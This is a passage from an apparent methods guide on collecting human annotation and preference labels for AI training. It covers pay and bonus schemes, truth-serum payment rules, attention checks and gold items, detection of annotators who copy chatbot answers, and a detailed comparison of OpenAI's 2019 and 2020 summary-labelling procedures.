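
Workers who had done more than ten images, and were by then earning 2 cents an image, were also about 14 points less accurate. The busiest workers in the disease-name study, by contrast, did slightly better than average. The less accurate workers may have been tired, unwilling to make an effort for so little pay, or hasty from the start, and the experiment can't separate these explanations.

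Competition also seems to affect how much work people do. Bible, Qi and Toyoura (2026), in *Small Data in Long-Term Environmental Vision*, paid students by the hour to rate how visible Mount Fuji was in webcam pictures. In a remote session with a leaderboard, the typical student worked for 118 minutes, compared with 95 in a similar session without one. Students matched the reference label about half the time in both sessions. The researchers did not assign students to sessions at random, and the leaderboard session was open for longer, so this is only weak evidence that the leaderboard kept people working.

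### What workers regard as acceptable pay

Huang, Fleisig and Klein (2023), in *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP*, surveyed Mechanical Turk workers and kept 148 usable responses. The lowest hourly rate respondents would accept for a task averaged $13.72, with a median of $12. An earlier study they cite put average earnings on the platform at $3.13 an hour, with a median of $1.77.

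These answers call for caution because workers have an obvious reason to give a researcher a high figure, and the survey's own pay of about $15 an hour may have served as an anchor. It is also odd that 70.4% of respondents said they earned more on Mechanical Turk than they would elsewhere. Even if the true minimum is lower, a project that pays $3 an hour probably deters many people who would do the work properly.

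More respondents said they would try harder for a bonus (73.0%) than for higher regular pay (49.3%). Some added that the effect of a bonus depends on trusting the requester, because requesters can pay it as late as they like or not at all.

Huang and colleagues also warn against very high rates. One worker explained that people rush through well-paid tasks to finish as many as possible before others take them all. High rates also attract spammers, which makes careful workers hurry. This happens because everyone competes for the same batch, so a team can pay well and avoid the race by reserving a fixed number of items for each annotator. Setting a minimum response time is not enough, since workers said they often just do something else until it runs out.

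### Paying annotators to match the majority

A team without gold items might pay a bonus for agreeing with other annotators. Suppose it pays 10 cents whenever an annotator's choice matches the majority of nine colleagues. An annotator prefers answer A but thinks each colleague has a 70% chance of choosing B. The chance that most of the nine choose B is then about 90%, so the annotator can expect about 9 cents for answering B and 1 cent for answering A.

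If everyone answers honestly and the expectation is right, two annotators agree 58% of the time. If everyone answers to get the bonus, they agree 100% of the time, but the labels contain less information because the preferences of the 30% who prefer A disappear from the data.

The bonus can even reverse the result. In the deposit example, 60% of people prefer the short answer. If all the annotators expect their colleagues to choose the longer one because it looks thorough, they will all choose it too, and the dataset will record a unanimous preference that most of them don't hold.

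Withholding pay can create this incentive even without a formal bonus. In the study by Zhang and others, managers who refused to pay annotators because of low agreement gave everyone who remained a good reason to guess what the rest would say.

Paying annotators for matching others makes more sense when the task has correct answers to find. Ho's proofreaders earned their bonus by comparison with other workers, but the best way to match them was to find real spelling mistakes. Shaw and colleagues found that asking workers to think about their peers' answers improved accuracy when combined with a financial incentive. This kind of payment rule encourages care rather than conformity only if careful people would reach the same answer independently.

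### Rewarding honest minority opinions

Economists have designed payment rules for questions with no known answer. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed asking people for their own answer and for a prediction of how others will answer. An answer earns a high score if it turns out to be more common than people predicted, even if few people gave it. The part of the score for a person's own answer is:

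score = log(actual share giving that answer / average predicted share)

Suppose people predict on average that 25% will choose A, and 30% do. A scores log(0.30/0.25), which is about 0.18, while B scores log(0.70/0.75), about −0.07. The minority answer earns more. (The average here is a geometric one, and a second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.)

The method relies on people treating their own opinion as weak evidence of what others think. Someone who prefers A will usually estimate A's popularity a little higher than other people do. They therefore expect A to be more popular than the average prediction, so answering honestly looks like the best strategy.

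A simpler related method, the peer truth serum, pays annotators for matching one other person, and pays more when the matching answer is rarer. If 25% of past choices on similar items were A, for example, the team might pay 12 cents for a match on A and 4 cents for a match on B. An annotator who prefers A and expects 30% of colleagues to choose it can expect 0.30 × 12 = 3.6 cents for answering A and 0.70 × 4 = 2.8 cents for answering B. A colleague who prefers B and expects only 22% to choose A can expect 2.6 cents for A and 3.1 cents for B. Both can expect to earn more by answering honestly. But if the first annotator expected only 20% to choose A, the expected payment would be 3.2 cents for lying and 2.4 cents for answering honestly.

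These schemes therefore depend on what annotators believe about each other, including whether they expect others to be honest. Annotators also have to understand the payment rule or trust it. Prelec's version adds a question to every item. The evidence that such schemes change behaviour is mixed. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports that the peer truth serum corrected biases that workers shared and raised accuracy by up to 80%. But a preregistered replication of the Bayesian truth serum found no significant difference between the answers of people paid under it and those of people paid only for finishing.

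### Evidence on preference labels

Most pay experiments measure accuracy on tasks with known answers, such as planted spelling mistakes or marked cells. They don't measure whether better pay makes annotators agree more about which AI answer is better or which post is harmful. In a yes-or-no task with independent errors, higher accuracy brings higher agreement. For example, if two annotators go from 80% to 85% accuracy, their agreement rate rises from 68% to 74.5%. This calculation doesn't apply when careful annotators disagree because they want different things.

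*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models preference annotators as either judging an item carefully or tossing a coin. The table shows how much agreement would improve under this model if a bonus stopped annotators from tossing a coin on half the items.

| Careful annotators who prefer the more popular answer | Agreement with coin tosses on half the items | Agreement with full care |
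|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50.5% | 52% |
| 90% | 58% | 82% |

On the closely contested comparison, even a perfectly effective bonus would raise agreement by only 1.5 points. A team that judged its pay scheme by agreement on such items would wrongly conclude that the bonus made no difference.

Bonuses therefore need to depend on items where careful people nearly always agree. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) took preference comparisons that a reward model predicted with high confidence and mixed them in with ordinary ones as gold items. They tested this with 90 paid annotators on Prolific, a platform for recruiting study participants. Annotators who got all the gold items right did better on the other comparisons than those who missed some, and this gap was larger than with obvious checks such as "Please select the first option".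 The experiment did not vary pay, so it shows that gold items can identify careful annotators but not that a bonus makes anyone more careful. Gold items chosen this way can also reproduce the reward model's biases, such as scoring long answers too highly.

*How Humans Help LLMs* instead bases the bonus on whether annotators are consistent with themselves, which doesn't require a correct answer. Its theoretical analysis also favours paying in proportion to the score over paying a single bonus for reaching a pass mark, because with a pass mark annotators can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. In the model, the company incurs a loss because it can't observe effort directly. If the formulas held at small numbers, checking 100 items instead of 25 would cut that loss by about 75% with proportional pay and 58% with a pass mark.

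Paying for consistency alone is risky, however. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would earn the full bonus without reading either one, so the team still needs gold items where the shorter answer is correct to catch this shortcut.

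## Screening annotators and checking attention

Good pay gives annotators a reason to be careful, but some will still click at random, misread the instructions or copy a chatbot's answers. Teams look for these people with four main kinds of check, and each kind misses somebody:

| Check | How it works | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualification test | Annotators label some items before the main job and need a minimum score | People who can't do the task or haven't understood it | People who are careful in the test and careless afterwards |
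| Attention check | An item tells the annotator which option to choose | People who aren't reading | People who read but misunderstand the task |
| Gold item | An ordinary-looking item has a label that the team fixed in advance | Careless people, and people who misunderstand the guidelines | Mistakes on items harder than the gold ones |
| Response-time filter | The team discards labels that came too fast for anyone to have read the item | Very fast clicking | People who click at random and then wait |

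A team can also repeat items, though an annotator who changes their answer may just have a weak preference.

None of these checks shows whether someone who does bad work is trying. In *POQue*, Vallurupalli, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) asked workers on Mechanical Turk to describe how short stories turn out for one of the people in them. They removed 26 workers and kept 163. Ten of the 26 had obviously worked in bad faith. The other 16 seemed to be trying, but didn't follow the instructions even after repeated feedback. Those 16 would probably have passed an attention check.

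Vallurupalli and colleagues told the two groups apart by examining each worker's first 10 to 30 annotations and replying with feedback. They decided against a qualification test of their own because it might have excluded capable people who misunderstood the task at first. They also paid everyone who seemed to have acted in good faith, including those whose work they discarded.

### How much agreement guessing costs

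Suppose annotators choose between two answers. Careful annotators agree with each other 80% of the time, and 20% of the pool guesses. Two annotators drawn at random are both careful 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). In the other 36% of pairs, at least one person is guessing, so the pair agrees half the time:

agreement = (0.64 × 0.80) + (0.36 × 0.50) ≈ 0.69

Removing every guesser restores agreement to 80% but can't raise it further, because the remaining disagreement is between people who were paying attention. The gain is much smaller when guessing is rare. If 5% of annotators guess, agreement is already 77%, so perfect screening adds only three points.

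Annotators who pass every attention check can still disagree a lot. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) recruited eight people on Prolific to label German TikTok comments for hostility towards immigrants, and removed two after a qualification test. The other six passed every attention check in the main round, but their alpha was only 0.43. Some of them may still have been careless, since there were only about three checks per 100 comments and they could pass one just by reading it.

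Readers often can't tell how much removing annotators changed agreement, because a paper may report agreement only for the annotators it kept. In *Contextualized Sensorimotor Norms* (2022), people rated how strongly words in sentences relate to perception and to action. The researchers compared each participant's ratings with the average of everyone else's and removed 18 of 264 participants for unusually low correlations. The remaining 246 had average correlations of 0.64 for perception and 0.47 for action.

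If the 18 had an average correlation of zero and were spread evenly over the two kinds of rating, the averages before the removal would have been about 0.60 and 0.44, so the removal probably added no more than about 0.04. The cutoff was two standard deviations below the mean, and only about six people would have fallen below it if the scores had followed a bell curve, so some of the 18 were probably careless. However, OpenAI's researchers found that dropping low-agreement labelers did not help.

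### When gold items remove an opinion

Gold items can raise agreement much more than this if they test opinions instead of attention. Suppose that on questions like the tenant's about the deposit, 60% of annotators prefer short answers and choose the shorter one 90% of the time, while the other 40% prefer thorough answers and choose the shorter one 10% of the time. All of them read carefully. The team's staff also prefer short answers, so they mark the shorter answer as correct on three gold items and keep the annotators who get at least two right.

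| | Before the filter | After the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators who like short answers | 60% | 98% |
| Agreement between two annotators | 51% | 80% |
| Votes for the shorter answer | 58% | 88% |

The rise from 51% to 80% comes from selecting people who share the staff's taste, not from more careful annotation. The filter passes 97% of those people and 3% of everyone else. That would be fair if the guidelines prescribed short answers, but in a project meant to find out what users prefer, it removes 40% of the preferences being studied.

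A team can do the same thing without gold items by removing whoever disagrees with the rest. Hakimi and colleagues removed two annotators, one of whom had passed the attention checks. They removed this annotator for agreeing too little with the others (an average kappa of 0.13) on whether comments portrayed immigrants negatively. Agreement that low suggests guessing, but it could also reflect different politics. The team didn't screen annotators for political views, which it lists as a limitation.

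The pattern of an annotator's disagreements can help distinguish carelessness from a different standard. Someone who clicks at random will be wrong on easy items as well as hard ones. Of the six annotators who stayed, one marked 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, while the others marked 18% to 33%. On clear-cut topics, the same person's rate was within a few points of everyone else's, which random clicking wouldn't produce.

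*Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) gives a more extreme example. Exact agreement on whether a text was stigmatising fell from 62% to 39% in a round that introduced a new annotator. The new annotator found stigma in 66.7% of the items, while the two returning annotators found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Given those rates, the new annotator had to disagree with each of the others on at least 37% of the items, however carefully all three read. Removing the new annotator would probably have restored the earlier level of agreement without showing whose standard was right.

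Retraining is a better first response to a gap like this. *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026) describes a project that paused annotators when their agreement fell below a threshold, retrained them on the ambiguous cases and had them qualify again. The project also made 2% of its items gold. At that rate, a team would need several hundred labels from an annotator before it could judge their accuracy with any confidence.

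### Choosing gold items

A gold item that tests attention should be one that careful people answer the same way even when their views differ. A team can find such items like this:

1. Draw candidates from the project's own items and have at least 15 people label them independently. The group should include people who are likely to disagree, such as some who like short answers and some who like long ones.
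2. Keep an item only if nearly everyone chose the same label and the guidelines give a reason for it. Drop it if the few dissenters mostly come from one side.
3. Make each label correct equally often. In preference comparisons, the shorter answer should be correct on half the gold items.
4. Act on a pattern of misses, not on one.

The size of the group matters. *HateCheck* (2020), a set of test cases for hate-speech detectors, kept a case only if at least four of five trained annotators agreed with the label its creators had intended. This rule was enough for cases written to be clear, and only 22 of 3,901 failed, but it would be too weak for ordinary items. If 60% of the population would choose one label for an item and 40% the other, at least four of five randomly chosen people will agree on a label 42% of the time.

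Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, used a larger group to choose check questions. Their annotators marked the themes in quotations from community conversations, and 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed on each check question for the main dataset. An item that splits people 60–40 would get that much agreement less than 3% of the time.

Attentive people can fail even these checks. The annotators failed 11.6% of them, about the same as the share of the earlier group who had dissented (one or two people in 15). The failures may therefore be very weak evidence of inattention. Each annotator saw two checks, so if the failures were independent, excluding everyone who failed at least one would have removed about 22% of the project's annotators.

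The third step in the list is necessary because annotators agree more often on some labels than on others. In Hakimi and colleagues' pilot, six annotators were unanimous on 63% of the comments that the majority considered harmless, but on only 30% of those it considered hostile. If the team had used all the unanimous comments as gold items, an annotator could have scored about 88% by answering "harmless" every time, without reading any of the comments.

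Some evidence suggests that near-unanimous labels are sound. An outside expert relabelled 120 of the comments without seeing the earlier labels and agreed with the majority on 96.3% of the unanimous comments and 71.8% of those the annotators had disagreed on.

### What an easy test says about hard items

The main drawback of this rule is that it leaves only easy gold items, which are a poor test of how people handle difficult ones. An annotator may catch every answer about the wrong subject and still miss a wrong deadline in a page-long answer about a deposit.

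*HREF* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of how well AI systems follow instructions, used an easy test of this kind. Candidates compared ten pairs of AI answers in which one was plainly better, and had to get at least nine right. Someone guessing between the two answers would pass about 1% of the time. Fifty people took the test, and the team hired 16. Those hired were native English speakers with degrees and an approval rating above 99% on Prolific. They earned $16 an hour and spent an average of three minutes on each comparison.

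Four of these annotators judged each of 1,752 pairs of answers. They could choose A, B or a tie, and chose a tie 4.9% of the time. On average, an annotator's choice matched the most common choice of the other three 67.0% of the time. Choosing A or B at random would have matched 48.2% of the time, so the chance-corrected figure is:

(0.670 − 0.482) / (1 − 0.482) ≈ 0.36

Two individuals probably agreed even less often, because a majority of three is more predictable than one person. If we ignore ties, 67% on this measure corresponds to between 62% and 67% agreement within pairs.

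People who got nine out of ten easy comparisons right agreed only moderately on ordinary ones. They agreed most on reasoning about numbers (74.3%) and least on open questions (59.5%), where answers can differ in detail and tone as well as accuracy. There was no unscreened group to compare them with, so agreement might have been much lower without the test. But the test can't have removed disagreements about things its items didn't cover.

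Low agreement is also a poor reason to remove someone, as the results on the open questions show. Always choosing the shorter answer matched the annotators' majority 61.6% of the time, slightly more often than a real annotator did. The difference may be due to chance, but a team that ranked people by agreement on these questions could easily have kept someone who looked only at length and dropped someone who read every word.

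### Annotators who copy a language model

Annotators who copy answers from a chatbot can raise agreement, whereas those who guess lower it. With the 60–40 split on the deposit question, two annotators agree 52% of the time. If 30% of the annotators paste the question into the same language model and it always picks the short answer, agreement rises to about 60%. A team that uses agreement as its main measure of quality would then see an improvement, despite having lost nearly a third of its independent judgments.

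Estimates of how often workers use language models vary widely, and most concern written answers instead of labels. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that about 30% of workers used one to summarise text. Asking them not to and blocking copy and paste cut the rate by about half. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found rates from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk in surveys with 250 participants. The study's countermeasures reduced language model use but didn't necessarily improve the data.

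*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) uses more direct evidence, matching ChatGPT histories donated by 408 Prolific workers with records of 712,930 submissions. It reports that AI-assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but routinely approved. The true rate could be higher, since the histories don't cover other chatbots and heavy users may be less willing to donate theirs. The choice of platform probably matters a great deal for a labelling project.

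Labels are also harder to check than text. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from crowd workers, and 44 had noticed answers from language models. The signs they mentioned most often were an AI-like writing style, which labels lack, and unusually fast work.

Working speed may not reveal that annotators are relying on a language model either. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, some annotators saw a model's suggested labels beside each quotation. They took 66 to 91 seconds per quotation, depending on the version, compared with 54 seconds for annotators without suggestions in the main dataset. They spent part of the extra time answering a question about how helpful the suggestions were. They followed the suggestions often enough to change the distribution of labels significantly,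 but didn't fail significantly more check questions. The researchers provided the suggestions, so these annotators weren't cheating, but the result shows that annotators can rely heavily on a model without failing more checks or working faster.

Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, looked directly for labels copied from LLMs. In one of their datasets, which contained 10,461 comparisons of AI answers, labels from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, were more strongly associated with a human's labels than two experts' labels were with each other. Screening annotators by how much they agree with the others might therefore have favored those who copied from an LLM.

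Their alternative is to have a language model label the items too, and to give annotators credit only for agreement that the model's labels can't explain:

score = matches with a colleague on the same item − matches between different items, among items that the model labelled alike

If a colleague chooses answer A on 70% of the comparisons where the model prefers A, an annotator who copies the model will match the colleague on 70% of them. The copier's choice on one comparison will also match the colleague's choice on a different one 70% of the time, so the score is 0.70 − 0.70 = 0. An annotator who judges independently might also choose A 70% of the time but match the colleague on 80% of the comparisons. The two annotators' choices on different comparisons would match only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), so the score would be 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22.

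To test the method, Zhang and colleagues replaced some real annotators with simulated cheats. Some copied GPT-4, some answered at random and some nearly always gave the most common label. On the preference comparisons, ranking people by plain agreement put a real annotator above a cheat 65% of the time on average. In the worst tenth of trials, it did so 40% of the time or less, below the 50% expected by chance. The method's score did so 85% of the time on average, and 77% or less in its worst tenth.

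Real cheats may be harder to catch than the simulated copyists, which used the model for every item. A real cheat might use it only for long answers. The score also works best when the team uses the same model as the cheats, which it has to guess.

Honest annotators can also get low scores. Someone who reads every answer but whose preferences happen to match the model's will score close to zero, just as someone who likes long answers will fail gold items written by people who like short ones. It is therefore safer to ask an annotator with a low score to explain a few of their choices than to remove them.

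## A full procedure in practice: OpenAI's summary comparisons of 2019 and 2020

Most experiments in the earlier sections changed one step of a labelling project. OpenAI changed nearly every step between two projects, in 2019 and 2020, in which people compared summaries written by language models. Labelers (OpenAI's word for annotators) often disagreed with the researchers about which summary was best in the first project, but in the second they agreed with the researchers about as often as the researchers agreed with each other. The results are dated because the models were far weaker than today's, but the two papers describe the labelling in useful detail.

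### The 2019 project

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on people's choices. Labelers saw a text with four possible outputs and picked the best one. In two of the four tasks, the model continued a passage from a book, either happily or with vivid description. In the other two, it summarised news articles or Reddit posts.

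The instructions were only a few lines long. A good summary of a Reddit post was useful, stated the important points accurately and made sense on its own, while a bad one included information that wasn't in the post. The researchers also supplied about 100 comparisons they had labelled themselves. Scale AI, a labelling company, did the rest:

1. Scale taught the task to a small number of trusted labelers.
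2. These people labelled a large set of items, and Scale kept the items on which several of them agreed as gold items.
3. Freelancers did most of the labelling, with gold items mixed in. Scale removed freelancers who did badly on the gold items.

Scale also had to work fast, because the researchers kept retraining the reward model on new labels while GPT-2 was learning from it. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from that person's labels. The gold items also became easier to spot as the model changed, because they came from the original GPT-2 and looked less and less like the ordinary items.

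The researchers later checked agreement on two of the tasks. For each task, two researchers labelled 100 items that five labelers had already judged. Two people choosing at random would agree 25% of the time.

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two researchers | 62% ± 5 | 61% ± 5 |
| A researcher and a labeler | 44% ± 5 | 38% ± 5 |
| Two labelers | 38% ± 2 | 46% ± 2 |

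These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text contradicts them, giving 38% and 46% as the agreement rates between researchers and labelers. In both versions, labelers matched the researchers far less often than the researchers matched each other.

A simple model suggests that the appendix is right. Suppose each person either recognises the best option or guesses, and researchers recognise it more often than labelers do. Chance-corrected agreement between two people is then the share of items that the first recognises times the share that the second does. For the Reddit summaries, it is 0.48 between researchers and 0.28 between labelers, so between a researcher and a labeler it should be:

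√(0.48 × 0.28) ≈ 0.37, which corresponds to about 52% agreement

The appendix's figure is only 38%. Random mistakes can't easily explain a gap that large, so the labelers probably shared a standard that the researchers didn't have. For the happy continuations, the model predicts 47%, close to the appendix's 44%. If the appendix's last two rows were swapped, the mismatch would be in the happy continuations instead, but Ziegler and colleagues were satisfied with those and had serious problems with the summaries.

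### How labelers came to prefer copied text

The trained model copied whole sentences from the original 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news articles. In a test with 1,024 texts from each source and three labelers per text, the majority still preferred the model's summary to the human-written one for 96% of the Reddit posts and 84% of the articles. The majority also preferred the first three sentences of the text to the human-written summary for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles.

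Copying has an advantage, because a sentence lifted from a post usually stays true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each source and found that 26 of the copying model's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries were accurate. For a model trained to imitate human-written summaries, the counts were 8 and 19. The instructions told labelers to penalise false information but did not mention copying.

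However, accuracy alone doesn't explain why labelers so strongly preferred copied text to summaries written by people. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labelers used copying as a quick test. Checking that a sentence appears in the post is much faster than working out whether it is the important one. This explanation is plausible, but it remains a guess because nobody watched the labelers work.

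In one Reddit post from the 2020 study, a woman with two jobs forgot to give one boss her schedule for the other job. She has no shifts this week as a result, and she asks how to make amends. The post opens with her age, her boss's age and the fact that she has two jobs. A summary that copies this opening is accurate but leaves out the mistake she is asking about.

Agreement between labelers can't reveal this shortcut, because two labelers who look for copied text will both choose the opening sentences. Scale's gold items might not have revealed it either, because their labels came from agreement among trusted labelers. If those labelers used the shortcut, a freelancer who chose the summary with the main point would have failed the test. Finding the problem required comparing the labels with the judgments of people who applied the intended standard, which the researchers did only after collecting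 the data.

The task was also difficult. When each of four summaries has a different flaw, a labeler has to decide which flaw matters least, and even the researchers agreed only about 60% of the time. An earlier version, in which labelers rated each output from 1 to 10, had worked no better. Many scores bunched around values like 7 and 8, so labelers could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy, and their standards shifted as the model's outputs changed.

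### The 2020 procedure

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out to fix this. The team, which included several people from the first project, defined the goal as summaries that were good "according to our judgments". The project was therefore prescriptive, because the labelers had to apply the researchers' standard. The team also sent out comparisons in large batches and retrained the models between batches, rather than collecting labels during training as the first project had. This left time to check the labels.

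The procedure became stricter over the project, but it generally went like this:

1. The researchers did many comparisons themselves. They then hired a few labelers, discussed disagreements with them and drafted instructions for a larger group.
2. New labelers did paid training on a shared set of comparisons. After some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The team kept labelers who met a minimum speed and a minimum rate of agreement with the researchers.
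3. Before seeing a post, labelers wrote down what they took each summary to mean. They then read the post and marked their preference on a nine-point scale running from one summary to the other.
4. Between 10% and 20% of each labeler's comparisons came from a shared pool. The team used these to measure agreement and showed labelers cases on which they had disagreed.
5. The researchers occasionally did the same comparisons as the labelers to measure how well each labeler matched them.

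Labelers could ask questions in a shared chat room and at office hours, and the researchers sometimes discussed disagreements with them on video calls. The team paid labelers by the hour, not per comparison, so the minimum speed was their only reason to hurry. It dismissed the lowest-performing labelers and kept the good ones throughout.

The third step is unusual in having labelers write down their interpretations of the summaries before reading the post. One model summarised the post about the two jobs by saying that the woman was now scheduled for the wrong week. Someone who reads the post first may miss the error because they interpret the summary in light of what happened, but someone who has already written "she has shifts in the wrong week" will see the contradiction when they reach the post. This step probably also made the copying shortcut less attractive, since labelers had to think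 about what a reader could learn from the copied sentences alone.

The instructions were much fuller than in 2019. They explained Reddit slang, gave an example of a labelled comparison and described six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. But OpenAI also told labelers that there were no firm rules for trading one quality against another and that they would learn to make these trade-offs through practice and feedback, so the training had to teach part of the standard.

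Labelers had a strong incentive to work out what the researchers would choose, because their jobs depended on it. That was their task in this project, though the same incentive would have been a serious fault in a survey of users' preferences. The final dataset of 64,832 comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

### Agreement in the 2020 project

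In the best-known result, labelers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Both figures come from pairs of summaries written by a single small model, the kind of pair the researchers had labeled most. The table lists the other rates Stiennon and colleagues report. The margins are one standard error, and guessing would produce 50% agreement.

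| Comparisons | Labeler and researcher | Two researchers | Two labelers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs from the small model | 77% ± 2 | 73% ± 4 | 69% ± 2 |
| All the data used to train the reward model | 73% ± 3 | Not reported | 72% |
| Final tests of the models on Reddit posts | 73% ± 3 | Not reported | 73% ± 2 |
| Hardest pairs | About 65% (weakest labelers) | About 65% | Not reported |
| Easiest pairs | About 85% (best labelers) | About 80% | Not reported |
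| Pairs the researchers had discussed | Not applicable | About 95% | Not applicable |

The hardest comparisons were between two varied summaries from the same model after it had been trained on human feedback. The easiest were between a human-written summary and one from a model without that training. The 95% rate is not comparable with the others because the researchers reached it after discussion.

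The four-point gap is within the margin of error, so the 77% does not mean that labelers were better judges of the researchers' standard than the researchers were. The 77% also looks a little too high beside the other figures in its row. If two large groups judge the same pairs, agreement between the groups can't exceed the average agreement within the groups, which is about 71% here. The extra six points may be due to chance, to the small number of researchers, or to the researchers having checked better-than-average labelers. The 73% for the whole training set is therefore a safer estimate of how well the data matched the researchers' judgments.

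Taking the majority choice of three labelers also raised agreement with the researchers, from 72% to 77% on the training comparisons that had enough labels. The team still collected only one label for most pairs because it preferred to label more pairs.

Agreement between labelers also depended on which model had written the summaries. It was 71% ± 3 for pairs from a larger model trained to imitate human-written summaries, and 60% ± 6 for pairs from a model of the same size that was also trained on human feedback. Corrected for chance, those rates are about 0.42 and 0.21. The second margin is wide, but one would expect agreement to fall when both summaries are good and the differences between them are smaller. Agreement can therefore drop as a project's model improves, even if its labelers are as careful as before.

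Even with a good procedure, some pairs of summaries are hard to judge. In one example, a woman writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress and is struggling to get her bridesmaids together. Her mother left when she was 14, and she is afraid of crying in the shop and offending her future mother-in-law. The first summary mentions both problems but wrongly says that she has doubts about trying on dresses. The second says only that she will probably cry and offend her mother-in-law, which is accurate but misses much of the post.

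Four labelers chose the first summary and three chose the second. The instructions "generally" gave essence more weight than accuracy, which favours the first summary, but they didn't specify how large an error could be excused. A stricter rule would have produced more agreement here. The team picked this pair to illustrate the trade-off, so it doesn't show how common such cases were.

### Comparing the two projects

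The raw agreement rates are not comparable, because labelers chose among four options in 2019 and two in 2020. Neither paper corrects for chance, but the calculation is simple if guessers choose every option equally often. For a researcher and a labeler, using the 46% from the main text of the 2019 paper:

2019: (0.46 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.28

2020: (0.77 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.54

The table applies the same correction to the other rates for Reddit summaries.

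| Who is compared | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| A researcher and a labeler | 0.28 (main text) or 0.17 (appendix) | 0.54 |
| Two researchers | 0.47 (main text) or 0.48 (appendix) | 0.46 |

Agreement between labelers and researchers roughly doubled going by the number in the main text and tripled going by the one in the appendix, while agreement between researchers hardly changed. If we instead use the 73% for the whole training set, the 2020 value for labelers and researchers would be 0.46, still a large improvement.

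But correcting for chance doesn't remove every difference between the two formats. Suppose two people agree that two of four summaries are good and two are bad, but can only guess which is better within each group. Asked to pick the best of the four, they agree half the time, for a corrected figure of 0.33. If they instead compare the same summaries in pairs, there are six possible pairs. They agree on all four that contain one good and one bad summary, and half the time on the other two, which makes 83%. The corrected figure is 0.67, twice as high, even though their opinions of the summaries are the same.

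The change of format could therefore have raised agreement from 0.28 to 0.54 with no improvement in the labelling. The best evidence that it didn't is the researchers' own corrected agreement, which stayed at about 0.47 through the same change. The format should have affected both groups' figures in roughly the same way, unless harder summaries or a change in the researchers' own consistency cancelled out its effect on theirs. The labelers' figure rose by about 0.27 more than the researchers' did, with a standard error of roughly 0.12. This is decent evidence that the labelling improved, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

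The 2020 figures also leave out comparisons on which the labeler or the researcher had no preference, whereas labelers in 2019 always had to choose. This difference probably matters less. If the team left out one comparison in ten, and labelers forced to choose on those would have picked at random, the 77% would fall to 74% and the corrected figure would fall from 0.54 to 0.49.

The biggest limitation is that the 2020 project changed many things at once, with new labelers, longer instructions, feedback, hourly pay, a different pace, different models and a filtered set of posts. The minimum agreement rate alone could have raised the figures by selecting people who already shared the researchers' preferences. The two papers don't separate this effect from the effect of the training, so a team that can adopt only some of these steps can't tell from this case which ones to keep.

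If the 2019 appendix is right, a team that measured only agreement between labelers would have missed most of the improvement. Corrected for chance, that agreement rose from 0.28 to between 0.37 and 0.46, depending on which 2020 comparisons one uses, while the labelers' agreement with the researchers rose from 0.17 to 0.54.

### Whether labelers still preferred copied text

Labelers' judgments of copied text are the best evidence that the 2020 labels measured something different. In 2019, labelers almost always preferred the opening of a Reddit post to the human-written summary, but in 2020 simple copying did badly. In three examples printed in the paper, the human-written summaries scored 6, 6 and 7 out of 7 for overall quality, while the first two sentences of the posts scored 3, 1 and 2. The comparison is imperfect because, for 2020, the team had removed some poor human-written summaries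 from the data and used two opening sentences instead of three. These changes alone are unlikely to have reversed so strong a preference.

The team also measured how often people chose the summary that copied more of the post. On pairs from the small model, labelers did so 58% of the time and researchers, whose standard the labelers were supposed to apply, 62% ± 4. Labelers chose the longer summary 54% of the time and researchers 56%. Labelers therefore did not favor copying or length more than the researchers did. Any team that suspects its labelers are taking a shortcut can make the same comparison. If labelers follow a feature such as length much more often than trusted judges do, they may be using it instead of reading.

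News articles were a different matter. The 2020 labelers still rated the first three sentences of an article above the human-written summary, by 6.23 to 5.54 on the seven-point scale. This looked like the old problem, so the researchers went through a sample of 143 cases. In 20 of them, the labeler had scored the copied sentences at least three points higher. The researchers read the labelers' explanations for these cases and agreed with them:

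- Thirteen of the 20 human-written summaries left out a key point of the article.
- Ten contained information that wasn't in the article at all.

The reference summaries were highlights from news websites, often written for readers who had already seen the headline. The copied sentences were about 50% longer and so covered more, but labelers still slightly preferred them after an adjustment for length. Stiennon and colleagues concluded that the labelers had been reasonable and the reference summaries were poor.

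Some of the preference for copied news text in 2019 may therefore have been reasonable too. The 2019 researchers suspected that labelers who chose copied text over human writing were taking a shortcut, but bad reference summaries would have produced the same result. Only reading individual cases could distinguish the two explanations, and 20 cases were enough to learn a good deal.

### Checking for drift and removing weak labels

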